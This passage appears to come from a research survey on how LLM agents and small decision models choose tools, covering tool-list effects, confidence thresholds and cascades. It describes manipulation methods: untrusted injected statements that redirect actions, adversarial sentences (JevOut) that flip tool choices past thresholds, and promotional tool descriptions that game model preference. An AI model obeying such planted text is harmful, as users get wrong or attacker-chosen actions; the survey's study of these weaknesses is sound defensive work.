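The agent schedules meetings and has three groups of five tools for finding a free time slot. All 15 tools do the same job and have neutral descriptions, but only one group works at any given time. Calls to the other groups return a bare failure message. Group A works for the first 15 turns, and then group B takes over without announcement. After turn 40, Ye splits each session into three continuations from the same saved state. B keeps working in one, A works again in another, and C works for the first time in the third. Another three-way split follows after turn 65.

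The comparison with the continuation in which B keeps working is what makes the test informative, because it shows how often the agent would have failed anyway. This table shows the share of turns between 41 and 65 in which the agent completed the task, averaged over 16 sessions per model:

| Model | B keeps working | Back to A | Change to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
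| mimo-v2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

All four models did worst when the working group of tools was one that had never worked before. In most of the failed turns, the agent called only tools from groups that had stopped working. Habit doesn't explain every failure, because, as Ye points out, an agent can persist with a group only if it has first settled on it, and some agents never had. deepseek-v4-pro's success depended on finding the working group early in the session. When it didn't, it tended to keep calling the wrong tools to the end.

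The high completion rate of gpt-5.5 has a different source. After the change to C, only 25% of its slot-finding calls went to group C, but it usually called several groups in the same turn and so included one that worked. This is a reasonable precaution for lookups, though it adds calls and delay. It would be a bad approach for bookings, where three successful calls could reserve three rooms. It also failed more often later in the session. When the working group had gone from A to B, back to A and then to C, gpt-5.5 completed 69% of the turns.

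The models reacted mainly to the latest change and less to older history. The share of calls that went to B differed by at most six percentage points between sessions that had reached B through A and those that had reached it through C.

Ye also tested an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. He measured its effect by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that sends half its calls to the working group after each of two changes scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

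| Model | Score without the instruction | Score with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| mimo-v2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The two stronger models could use the failure messages once they had a rule for doing so. The rule hardly helped the other two, and mimo-v2.5 became slightly more likely to call only failing tools when the working group was new.

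The record of earlier successes is relevant because, until the change, it was the best guide to which group of tools worked. An agent has to rely on it at first, then stop when new results contradict it. A harness that deleted old tool results might weaken an outdated habit, but it would also delete the evidence about which tools work.

### Information from sources the model should not rely on

Outdated information also reaches agents as text, such as saved notes and old customer records. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such text affects a decision that the application's rules require to be based on other sources. Provenance means where information comes from. The same information can be acceptable for one decision but not for another. An old address in the agent's memory doesn't matter when the agent decides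 whether to send an email, but the agent might use it instead of the current address when filling in the recipient.

The researchers assembled 450 tasks, 100 of them adapted from BFCL. Each task has one correct next action, and they checked its tool and two arguments separately. They added one statement to the prompt. In a task where the customer wants to exchange an item, the statement might be "Cancel Order, not Exchange Items". One version labeled the statement as coming from a trusted, current source, and the other labeled it as coming from an untrusted, external one. Everything else stayed the same, including the model's policy on which sources count.

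The five models tested are open, general-purpose models, all fairly small or old by current standards. The percentages are shares of wrong decisions, except in the last column, which shows how often the two labels led to different decisions.

| Model | No added statement | Rival marked untrusted | Rival marked trusted | Decision depended on the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
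| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 1.0% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0% | 6.0% | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 7.4% | 14.7% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5% | 28.1% | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| All five | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.2% | 5.4% |

When the added statement supported the correct action, switching its label from trusted to untrusted changed only 1.7% of decisions. When it supported a rival action, the switch changed 5.4%, mostly for the better, correcting 4.0% of decisions and spoiling 1.2%. The rise in errors from 6.7% to 9.5% after a rival statement was added is more worrying, because the prompt explicitly marked that statement as untrusted.

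A model whose decisions barely depend on the label can still be easy to mislead. Qwen3-30B made the same decision under both labels nearly every time, but its error rate tripled with either label. The figures for trusted rivals are harder to interpret, because a model has some reason to cancel the order if a trusted, current source says to, even though the test counts this as an error.

Untrusted text also affected the model's internal scores. Liao and colleagues computed the log-odds of the correct tool name or argument by taking the logarithm of each token's probability divided by the probability of everything else, then adding up the results. An untrusted rival lowered this score by 1.10 on average and a trusted one by 2.08, so the untrusted label removed about half of the effect. As in the hotel example, many of these shifts were too small to change the decision.

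The policy reduced errors caused by untrusted rivals from 14.9% of decisions to 9.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from Mistral-Small, whose error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, and Llama, whose rate fell from 13.7% to 7.4%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite did not improve.

The prompts in these tests still contained all the valid information, which might hide a model's dependence on the other text, so the researchers removed one valid item at a time. In a baggage task, the user had authorised two bags, but an old saved preference was for four. Qwen3-4B entered two bags when the prompt included both. It entered four when the user's authorisation was removed, and two again when the old preference was removed as well.

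In 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons across four models, the model was right with everything present, wrong when one valid item was removed, and right again when the unauthorised text was removed too. In 24.6%, the model's decision without the valid item depended on whether the unauthorised text remained. Many of those prompts may no longer have contained enough information to decide. In that case, neither decision was clearly right, and an agent should ask the user.

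The published totals combine tool choices with argument choices, and two thirds of the decisions were about arguments, so the rate for tool choice alone could be higher or lower. The researchers also built every task to contain conflicting information, which may be less common in real conversations. The baggage case could still arise in practice if a harness shortens a long conversation by cutting the message in which the user authorised two bags but keeps the saved preference. The agent would then have only the wrong number.

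## The effect of the tool list: number, similarity, wording and order

The tool list is part of the context, so a developer who adds or rewords one tool can change how often a model chooses another. The softmax formula alone produces some of this effect. In the hotel example, `book_hotel` had a score of 2.0 and a probability of 0.79. If the developer adds a partner company's `reserve_room` and the model scores it at 1.8, the probability of `book_hotel` drops to 0.48, even though its score hasn't changed.

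In this calculation, `book_hotel` remains 4.5 times as likely as `search_hotels`. In a real model that ratio can change too, because the model processes all the descriptions together and adding one can shift the scores of the others.

### Number of tools

Li tested how the number of tools affects choice by adding tools unrelated to the request, drawn at random from the whole BFCL benchmark. The test used 400 BFCL requests, 80 for each of five list lengths. LAYA did much worse with longer lists, getting every request right with two tools but only 53.8% with 50. Jev got at least 98.8% right at every length.

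LAYA's released code explains the decline. All the options together get 192 tokens, of which the code sets 16 aside and divides the rest equally, with a minimum of four per option:

tokens per option = max(4, (192 − 16) / K)

K is the number of options. Rounded down, this gives the following allowances:

| Tools in the list | Tokens per option |
|---|---|
| 2 | 88 |
| 5 | 35 |
| 10 | 17 |
| 20 | 8 |
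| 50 | 4 |

Li had already shortened the descriptions to 110 characters, or very roughly 25 tokens. LAYA therefore probably began to lose text somewhere between 5 and 10 tools, and with 50 it had only the first few words of each option. Two tools described as "Calculate the area of a circle" and "Calculate the area of a triangle" might both shrink to "Calculate the area of". The drop to 53.8% reflects this limit more than it reflects how well decision models handle long lists in general. The general models in *LongFuncEval* had no such limit, but most of their scores also fell as the lists grew.

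*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested the general model Qwen3-235B with lists of two to five interchangeable tools for judging whether a text is positive or negative. The model favoured some tools over others at every list length. The strength of its preference depended more on which tools were in the list than on how many there were, and did not rise or fall steadily as the list grew.

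### Similar tools

Li reran the same requests with lists of the same lengths, this time filled with the functions whose names and descriptions shared the most words with those of the correct tool, excluding near-duplicates. LAYA's accuracy with 50 tools fell to 31.3%. The table averages over all five list lengths and includes DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a recent general language model that Li prompted for comparison.

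| System | Random tools | Similar tools | Similar tools, only one of them valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 99.5% | 84.5% | 98.9% |
| LAYA | 84.0% | 54.0% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.5% | 83.0% | – |

Jev and DeepSeek each lost about 15 points, but much of this loss may come from the test. Li had DeepSeek list every tool that could fulfil each request, and it found a second valid tool in 19.8% of the items. It listed only the official tool in 281 of the 400 items (70.2%), and these accounted for only about 3 of Jev's 62 wrong choices. On the remaining 119, Jev agreed with the official answer about half the time, as one would expect if many of them had two equally good tools.

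The audit can hide mistakes. If DeepSeek wrongly accepts a tool as valid, the item drops out of the last column, along with any similar mistake by Jev. Li acknowledges that the filter may favour models that judge as a language model does. Even allowing for this, LAYA is clearly weak, since it got more than a third of the unambiguous items wrong.

Jev's 98.9% is also some evidence against the idea that tool choices flip easily because the tools in a list resemble one another. Similar tools rarely misled Jev when the request was short and complete. But Li added no background remarks, so the test can't show whether a remark does more damage when a similar tool is available. The tools were also not very alike, with an average similarity of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

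### Tools that accept the same data

Tools can also compete because they take the same input. Suppose the travel assistant has a tool, `get_hotel_photos`, which accepts the hotel number that `search_hotels` returns. A model could call it without causing an error, although a booking doesn't require photos. In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) call such functions connected and built a test generator, FuncBenchGen, to measure their effect.

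FuncBenchGen generates functions with meaningless names such as `func_yep`, each of which turns one or more input values into one output value. The descriptions give only the types of the inputs and outputs. The model starts with some known values and has to find a target value by calling 5, 10 or 20 functions in a workable order. FuncBenchGen also adds 10, 20 or 40 functions that the task doesn't need. These extra functions are called "connected" if they accept a value from the correct path and "disconnected" otherwise.

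In most of the seven general models tested, all from 2025, connected functions did the most harm. On tasks with five required functions, GPT-5 succeeded 80.0% of the time when the list contained only those five. Its success rate averaged 62.5% across lists with 0, 10, 20 and 40 connected functions added. If both figures come from the same runs, it averaged about 57% when connected functions were present. The size of the drop is uncertain because the 80.0% comes from only 20 tasks.

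GPT-5 did better with disconnected functions than with no extra functions, while Gemini-2.5-Pro did worse. Maekawa and colleagues suggest that the extra functions may have led GPT-5 to consider its calls more carefully, but they did not test this.

A task counts as a failure if the final value is wrong, so these rates don't measure individual tool choices. The records of faulty calls come closer to doing so. GPT-5 never called a function that didn't exist, but in 79.6% of its 6,054 faulty calls it used a value that it had not yet obtained. In many of these cases, it may have called a function before calling the one that supplies its input.

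Forgetting earlier results seems to explain part of the problem. When Maekawa and colleagues made every function also return all the values found so far, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%, although this added no new information. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-235B gained little or did slightly worse.

### Wording of descriptions

The cleanest way to measure the effect of wording is to offer two tools that do the same thing. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 BFCL requests that each come with a single tool and added a copy of that tool with an edited description. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first tool. The table gives the ratio of correct uses of the edited tool to correct uses of the original.

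| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that the tool is the most effective and should be called whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Longer description | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| "Trusted by OpenAI." | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide." | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| All six edits above | 12.2 | 11.2 |
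| Professional tone | 1.1 | 1.0 |

With all six edits, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%. It still handled about 80% of requests correctly, because both tools worked. The ratios therefore measure preference between equally capable tools rather than error rates. Faghih and colleagues did not test whether the same sentences could lead a model to choose a tool that can't do the job.

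The most effective single edit is partly an instruction, since it tells the model to call the tool. Without the instruction, claiming only that the tool was the most effective one for its purpose still gave ratios of 4.4 for GPT-4.1 and 3.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. Following such a claim isn't unreasonable when the list contains no other evidence of quality, but anyone who writes a tool description can make the claim, whether or not it is true.

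Reasoning before the call did not protect against this. In a wider comparison of ten models, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini correctly used the tool with the strong claim in 87.2% of cases and the original in none. The published version of the study, *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), extends the comparison to 17 models. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B are several generations old, so the ratios may differ for current models.

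Blankenstein and colleagues looked at preferences among real tools, whose descriptions they had not edited. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, with 100 requests for each group. To measure how unevenly a model spread its calls, they used the following formula:

δ = ½ Σ_i |P_i − 1/K|

P_i is the share of calls that went to tool i, and K is the number of tools. If one of five tools gets 60% of the calls and the others get 10% each, δ is 0.4, meaning that 40% of the calls would have to move to make the shares equal. For the seven general models tested, mostly from 2024 and 2025, δ averaged between 0.25 and 0.37 over the ten groups. Five of the models tended to favour the same tools.

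The researchers then tried to predict each tool's share from seven features, such as its age, the length of its description and the number of promotional words. The best predictor was how closely the description matched the request in meaning, but it was weak, with correlations of 0.11, 0.33 and 0.41 with a tool's share for three models. All seven features together explained 14% of the variation in GPT-4.1 mini's choices and at most 39% for any model.

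Blankenstein and colleagues counted promotional words such as "robust" in ordinary descriptions and found no clear effect. This seems to conflict with the results of Faghih and colleagues, who added an outright claim that one tool was the best. But a model might act on such a claim and still ignore words like "robust".

Changing one tool's description also affected how often the model chose other tools. When Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the description of the tool that Gemini 2.5 Flash chose most, its share in one group of tools fell to almost nothing and another tool took over its calls. In two other groups, the calls spread out among the other tools. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools reversed their popularity in one group and had little effect in another.

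Familiarity from training may explain some preferences that the descriptions do not. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text about a single tool, that tool's share of the calls in its group rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, though the model still chose the others far more often.

One proposed way to even out the calls is to have a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, list every tool that suits the request, and then have software pick one at random. For GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced δ from 0.34 to 0.11. In a separate test with eight candidates per request, the smaller model found 88.6% of the suitable tools, and 99.6% of the tools it listed were suitable.

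Every request in that test had at least two suitable tools, so the results don't show how well the method works when only one tool is right. Picking at random also gives a slow or expensive tool as many calls as a better one. The method suits a marketplace in which several companies sell the same service. It would be of little use to the travel assistant, whose tools all do different things.

### Names that contradict descriptions

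A tool's name and description can also suggest different choices. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the name or the description, using 1,200 yes-or-no decisions such as whether a customer's conversation needs a human agent. Normally, the option named "yes" is defined to mean that a human is needed. The researchers swapped the definitions, so that "yes" meant no human was needed, and stated this explicitly in the input. A model that follows the definitions should then switch to the other name.

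They tested Jev, a different version of LAYA from the one in Li's study, and Open-Jev, an open model unrelated to OpenSourceJev. The table shows how often each model returned a different definition after the exchange, for several kinds of names. Open-Jev's figures and LAYA's figures for random strings each include 600 further questions.

| Option names | LAYA | Open-Jev | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 76.9% | 19.5% | 32.5% |
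| 0 / 1 | 6.5% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| A / B | 6.0% | 26.0% | 1.7% |
| Random strings | 6.9% | 11.7% | 2.0% |

LAYA mostly followed the names "yes" and "no" rather than their new meanings. Jev did so in about a third of decisions. With meaningless names, both models nearly always kept choosing the same definition. Open-Jev fits this pattern less well because it switched definitions more often with A and B than with "yes" and "no".

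These names are deliberately misleading, and the decisions are not tool choices. Sun and colleagues also ran LAYA on 683 questions with 3 to 16 options, which is closer to the size of a tool list. Replacing the names with letters changed 52.4% of its decisions and cut its accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%, although the definitions stayed the same. In at least some of these questions, the original name was itself the answer, such as the number a program would output, so replacing the names removed a useful cue.

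*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* traces the effect to one line of code in the open models. LAYA's software writes each option into the model's input as a name followed by a definition, while Von's writes only the definition. When the researchers removed the names from LAYA's input, renaming the options no longer had any effect. When they added names that contradicted the definitions to Von's input, its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 22.8%. They did not change the weights of either model.

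In the JevOut experiment, the search flipped about four in five of Von's correct tool choices, even though Von's software leaves out the option names. Unless the tool names also appeared in the descriptions or the conversation, this means that added sentences can mislead a decision model that never reads its tools' names.

Large general models may rely less on names. In tests by Blankenstein and colleagues, scrambling or exchanging only the tool names affected Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 less, and less consistently, than scrambling the descriptions did. The two kinds of test differ too much to compare directly, because with the interchangeable tools no choice was wrong.

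### Order

The order of a tool list normally carries no information about which tool is right. Even so, when Li reversed the options, LAYA changed nearly a third of its decisions, though Jev changed very few. The test covered 1,000 decisions of several kinds, so the rates for tool choice alone may differ. LAYA changed even more of its decisions on long lists, 53% when there were 60 to 77 options. When asked whether a cheap language model could handle a request, LAYA chose yes for 58.5% of requests with the options in their original order and 82.3% with the order reversed.

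General models can have a strong preference for the first tool when two tools are identical. Faghih and colleagues gave each model two copies of a tool with the same description:

| Model | Used the first copy correctly | Used the second copy correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80.2% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.7% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1 used at least one copy correctly in 81.0% of cases, so when it used the second copy, it must nearly always have called the first as well.

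Blankenstein and colleagues also applied their measure of unevenness to positions in the list. With five tools, the measure can be at most 0.8. It ranged from 0.17 for Qwen3-235B to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the value that would result if one position drew about 70% of the calls. Position mattered most in groups where the model had no clear favourite, and least where one tool dominated.

Order therefore seems to act partly as a tiebreaker, which would fit Jev's stability in a test where most lists had one clearly correct answer. In the hotel example, listing `cancel_booking` first would probably not make a model cancel a trip. But if `book_hotel` and the partner company's `reserve_room` have nearly equal scores, their order could decide which company gets the booking.

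## What goes wrong when software acts on tool probabilities

A harness that receives a probability for each tool can hold back a low-probability call and check with the user or a more capable model first. This only helps if the wrong tool has a low probability, but in the JevOut experiment it often had a high one.

### Three ways to use the probabilities

The simplest harness runs whichever tool has the highest probability, whether that probability is 0.40 or 0.99.

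A more cautious harness runs the most likely tool only if its probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise prompts the user to decide. The table shows the hotel example with a threshold of 0.7. The right tool is `book_hotel`, and a remark raises the score of `search_hotels` by an invented amount.

| Rise in the score of `search_hotels` | Likeliest tool | Harness without a threshold | Harness with a threshold of 0.7 |
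|---|---|---|---|
| None | `book_hotel`, 0.79 | Books | Books |
| 1.0 | `book_hotel`, 0.60 | Books | Asks the user needlessly |
| 2.0 | `search_hotels`, 0.61 | Searches by mistake | Asks the user and avoids the mistake |
| 3.0 | `search_hotels`, 0.81 | Searches by mistake | Searches by mistake |

The threshold prevents one of the two mistaken searches, but it also holds up a correct booking.

In a cascade, the harness runs a decision model first and acts on its choice if the probability reaches the threshold. Otherwise, it hands the step to a stronger, slower model instead of asking the user. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this the simplest kind of cascade and warns that it is unreliable unless the first model is well calibrated. The stronger model reads the same conversation, so handing over the step doesn't help if the remark about the sister's search misleads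 that model too. Some of the JevOut additions misled models other than the one they were written for, although none of those was a large general model.

### What a cascade gained in REFLEX

Wu and Lim (2026) built a cascade around Jev in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*. At each step, Jev receives the current state and a list of allowed actions, such as calling a certain tool or finishing the task. REFLEX runs the action Jev chooses if Jev's confidence reaches the threshold and the software can carry out the action as it stands. Otherwise, REFLEX calls a large general model, which also writes any free text. Jev can take over again at the next step.

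The main test used 100 simulated tasks, with Qwen3.8-Max as the large model. A task counted as completed if it ended in the right state and the agent had followed the rules. For comparison, Wu and Lim tested a smaller general model, Qwen3.8-Flash, both alone and with the option to call the large model.

| System | Tasks completed | Calls to the large model per task |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 88% | 4.10 |
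| Small model alone | 87% | 0 |
| Small model that can call the large one | 87% | 2.04 |
| REFLEX, threshold 0.5 | 95% | 1.12 |
| REFLEX, threshold 0.7 | 91% | 1.30 |
| REFLEX, threshold 0.8 | 91% | 1.93 |
| REFLEX, threshold 0.9 | 88% | 2.18 |
| REFLEX, threshold 0.95 | 88% | 2.30 |

With a threshold of 0.5, REFLEX completed seven more tasks than the large model alone and made 72.7% fewer calls to it. The cost per task fell from 1.5 to 0.8 cents.

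Raising the threshold led to more calls and fewer completed tasks. At 0.5, Jev made 251 decisions without help. Of these, 250 were valid and the other did no harm, so a stricter threshold had almost no errors to prevent. It mainly gave more work to Qwen3.8-Max, which failed 12 of the 100 tasks when it worked alone. Wu and Lim later repeated the test with three large models. Each time, Jev handled the same 66 tasks by itself and completed them all. Every failure was in the 34 tasks where it handed over at least one step.

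The 100 tasks left little room for a cascade to prove its worth, since the small model completed 87 of them without any help. Wu and Lim therefore ran 60 further tasks from τ²-bench, an outside benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated user:

| System | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 90.0% | $0.211 |
| Small model alone | 76.7% | $0.019 |
| Small model that can call the large one | 91.7% | $0.041 |
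| REFLEX, threshold 0.5 | 85.0% | $0.057 |

REFLEX cost about a quarter as much as the large model alone, but the small model that could ask for help cost even less. The differences in success between these three systems could be due to chance. An audit found no wrong tool choices in the conversations, so this test couldn't measure how well a threshold catches them. Neither test included remarks that might mislead a model, which are the cases where a threshold most needs testing.

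### How many misleading additions a threshold would stop

The JevOut results allow an estimate. Xu and colleagues recorded how often their search found an addition that gave the wrong tool a probability of at least 0.7. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages for tool choice.

| System | Choices flipped | Wrong tool reached 0.7 | Flips that a threshold of 0.7 would stop |
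|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| OpenSourceJev | 67 | 66 | 1 |
| Von | 46 | 23 | 23 |
| Plain Qwen scorer | 11 | 11 | 0 |

The threshold would have reduced Jev's flipped choices from 60 to 51 out of 70, but it would have made almost no difference for OpenSourceJev and the plain scorer. Simple additions would also have passed the threshold. Gemma's single sentences, written without feedback, flipped 45 of Jev's choices, and in 44 of these the wrong tool's probability reached 0.7.

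The threshold would have stopped half of Von's flips, but Von also gives lower probabilities than Jev when it is right. Before any text was added, 39% of Von's correct decisions across all seven datasets had a probability below 0.7, compared with 21% of Jev's. A harness that used this threshold with Von would therefore also hold back many correct decisions.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 has a similar drawback for Jev. Of its 70 correct tool choices on the unaltered text, 19 had a probability below 0.9, so the harness would not have run more than a quarter of the calls it could safely have run. The benefit is harder to estimate because the search stopped once the wrong tool reached 0.7, without trying to find additions that would push the probability past 0.9. Someone who knew that a harness used the higher threshold could keep searching.

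Remarks that mislead a model by accident may raise the wrong tool's probability less than these additions did. If so, a threshold would stop a larger share of the wrong choices they cause. The JevOut data can't settle this, because the neutral sentences flipped only one of Jev's 70 choices.

### Good calibration on average

Good calibration would not solve the problem, because it describes a large group of choices and a harness acts on one choice at a time. Among tool choices with a well-calibrated probability of 0.95, about one in twenty would still be wrong, and the harness could be acting on one of those.

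Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 tool choices, assigns each a probability of 0.95, and gets 950 right. Then suppose the user adds a harmless remark in ten of those 950 conversations, and the model switches to a wrong tool, again with a probability of 0.95. The share of correct choices falls from 95% to 94%, which a calibration test could easily miss. Yet the assistant chooses the wrong tool for those ten users, and would probably do so again if they sent the same message.

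An average over many kinds of questions can also hide large errors on one kind. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on 10,938 questions from ten fields. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. Jev's average gap was 0.053, smaller than for any of the nine general language model configurations they tested.

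They then gave Jev 100 questions with known odds. Each question described how common four labels were, and Jev had to judge which one applied to an unseen case. The most likely label had an average true probability of 35.6%. Jev picked it every time but gave it an average probability of 89.4%. A harness with a threshold of 0.7 would have acted on most of these choices, although the label would be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

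Part of this gap may come from how Jev interprets such questions. A model can be almost certain which of four labels is the likeliest even if that label is probably wrong. A harness receives only the number, so it can't distinguish confidence that a label is correct from confidence that it is the likeliest of the four. Similarly, a user who tells a travel assistant "Sort out my hotel for Friday" might want a search, a booking or a cancellation, and a high probability for one of them could mean only that it is the best guess.

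### Choosing a threshold and counting the savings

Developers usually choose a threshold by trying several values on test data. Li examined harnesses that use a decision model to determine whether an expensive step is necessary, such as sending a retrieved text to a large model. A developer might accept wrongly skipping the step in 5% of the cases that need it, and pick the threshold that gives exactly 5% on the test data. Reporting that 5% is then no evidence that the threshold works on other data, because the developer chose the threshold to produce it.

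Li instead chose the threshold on a random half of the data, measured the error rate on the other half, and repeated this 500 times. The typical rate stayed close to 5%, but about half of the attempts exceeded 5%. In the worst twentieth of attempts, the rate was at least 6–8% for a test with 800 cases that needed the step, and at least 10–17% for tests with 100 to 200 such cases. A developer who promises a 5% error rate after tuning a threshold on a hundred examples could therefore see three times as many errors.

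Li's first report also overstated how much money a decision model can save. In that test, Jev screened requests for safety, and the harness sent only the suspicious ones to a general model for review. The reported saving of 23.9% fell to 4.3% after Li included the cost of screening. With a lower threshold, which sent more requests to the general model, screening and review together cost 4.7% more than reviewing every request.

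The test concerned safety and not tool choice, but the same arithmetic applies to any cascade. If the first model costs C₁ per request, the second costs C₂, and the harness passes on a share r of the requests, the average cost is:

cost per request = C₁ + r × C₂

The first model has to read every request, including those it passes on, so a cascade saves money only if the first model handles more than C₁ / C₂ of the requests itself. In Li's test, one Jev call cost about a fifth as much as one review, so screening saved money only if it kept more than about a fifth of the requests from review. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives an example that omits C₁ for the requests that the first model passes on. The omission matters little if the first model is far cheaper than the second, but it would have mattered at Li's prices.

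Screening did save time, since more than a third of requests no longer had to wait several seconds for a review.

A cascade can also reduce accuracy. Li used LAYA's answer whenever its confidence was at least 0.9 and sent the other cases to Jev. The test covered 2,100 decisions, including tool choices and several other kinds. LAYA's confident answers were wrong about a quarter of the time, so the cascade got 70.7% of the decisions right, compared with 76.7% for Jev alone. For every million decisions, the cascade saved $16 but made about 60,000 more errors.

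Even a sound threshold fails if the harness compares it with the wrong number. LAYA returns a field named `confidence`, which is calculated on a different scale from the probability of the chosen option. The two differ by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.01 for Jev. A harness that applied a 0.7 threshold to this field could wrongly run or hold back calls without producing an error message.

### When no tool is the right choice

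Decision models are better at picking a tool than at detecting when none is needed. In Li's test on BFCL requests, Jev called a tool for 40.0% of the requests that needed none, and LAYA did so for 74.7%. Jev missed only 2.7% of the requests that needed a tool, and LAYA missed 6.7%.

Wu and Lim found the same weakness in Jev. On BFCL, it chose the right function in 98.4% of 1,800 decisions, but was right in only 52.0% of 100 decisions about whether to call any function. The wrong calls had an average confidence of 0.778, so a threshold of 0.7 would have let some of them through.

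In another of their tests, with 1,440 decisions, Jev made no mistakes in ordinary tool selection. But it was right only 68.8% of the time when deciding whether to ask for clarification, and 51.2% when deciding whether a risky action was permissible. A high score for tool selection is therefore poor evidence that an agent will hold back when it lacks information or permission.

Adding a "none of these" fallback option helps only if the model picks it when no other option fits. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in the Fallback* by giving four open decision models, each with about 4 billion parameters, short texts to sort into 15 named categories or "Other". The texts were requests to an assistant, messages to a bank and general questions. They did not test hosted Jev, and the task was classification rather than tool choice.

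Each text appeared in two situations. In one, the list included the text's category, which was the correct choice. In the other, the researchers moved that category into "Other", which became the correct choice. They also defined "Other" in two equivalent ways, by naming the categories it covered or by saying it covered everything except the 15 listed, which gave four versions of each text.

The models got all four versions right for between 18.2% and 81.0% of texts, depending on the model and the dataset. Misunderstanding the texts doesn't fully explain the failures. Intern-Decision, one of the four models, had correctly classified 329 general questions in a separate test. It got 97.9% of these right when the right category was on the list, but only 23.1% when the right answer was "Other", defined by exclusion.

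The wording of the definition also mattered. On the assistant requests, the model JevK5 correctly chose "Other" 57.3% of the time with one definition and 59.1% with the other, yet switching definitions changed a third of its choices. In the hotel example, a developer might define "Other" as "refunds and complaints" or as "anything except searching, booking and cancelling". Even if the assistant received no other kinds of request, so that both definitions covered the same ones, the choice of definition could change which users got the wrong tool.

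Xie and colleagues also tested whether a model can decide when to hand over to a stronger one. They told the model how good a fast answer and a slow answer would be, how much more the slow one cost, and how heavily to weigh that cost. They tested each input with two weights, one that made "Fast" the right choice and one that made "Defer" right. None of the four models got both right for any input, and two always chose "Fast". When the researchers calculated the value of each option and included it in the input, two of the models got every pair right.

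Those two models could compare the finished values but not calculate them. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026), a study of Jev and 23 open configurations, similarly reports that Jev cannot make decisions that a general language model makes only by writing out intermediate steps. A request such as "Cancel whichever booking costs more after the discount" requires such a decision. A cascade should hand it to a general language model, but will do so only if the decision model's probability drops below the threshold.

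### Errors over a whole task

Choosing one wrong tool can disrupt the rest of a task. Duan and colleagues measured this with τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. In the standard setup, the general model DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the tools and wrote the arguments. In the comparison, Jev chose each next step, either a tool call or a reply to the customer, and DeepSeek wrote the arguments and replies.

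| Measure | DeepSeek alone | Jev choosing the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shop tasks completed | 86.1% | 73.9% |
| Airline tasks completed | 58.0% | 48.0% |
| All tasks completed | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Median time per task | 267 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time exceeded by the slowest 5% of tasks | 696 seconds | 816 seconds |

Jev made the typical task 40% faster, but fewer tasks succeeded and the slowest ones took longer. Duan and colleagues traced the long runs mainly to failed tasks. In some, Jev had picked an unsuitable tool, and in others DeepSeek had written wrong arguments. Either error could lead to repeated lookups and retries until the task ran out of time. Each task ran only once, so part of the drop in success may be due to chance.

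These results seem to conflict with the audit by Wu and Lim, which found no wrong tool choices in τ²-bench. REFLEX had a threshold and a large model to fall back on, but the two studies also used different tasks and general models, so the contrast doesn't show that the threshold prevented the errors.

A small error rate per choice can become a large one per task. If each choice has the same chance r of going wrong, and the choices are independent, the chance of at least one error in n choices is:

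P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

In the JevOut experiment, Jev's flip rate for neutral sentences was 1.4%, with a plausible range of about 0.25% to 7.7%. The table shows what these rates would mean for tasks of different lengths if the user added a neutral sentence before every choice.

| Flip rate per choice | 5 choices | 10 choices | 20 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (lower limit) | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 1.4% (measured) | 7% | 13% | 25% |
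| 7.7% (upper limit) | 33% | 55% | 80% |

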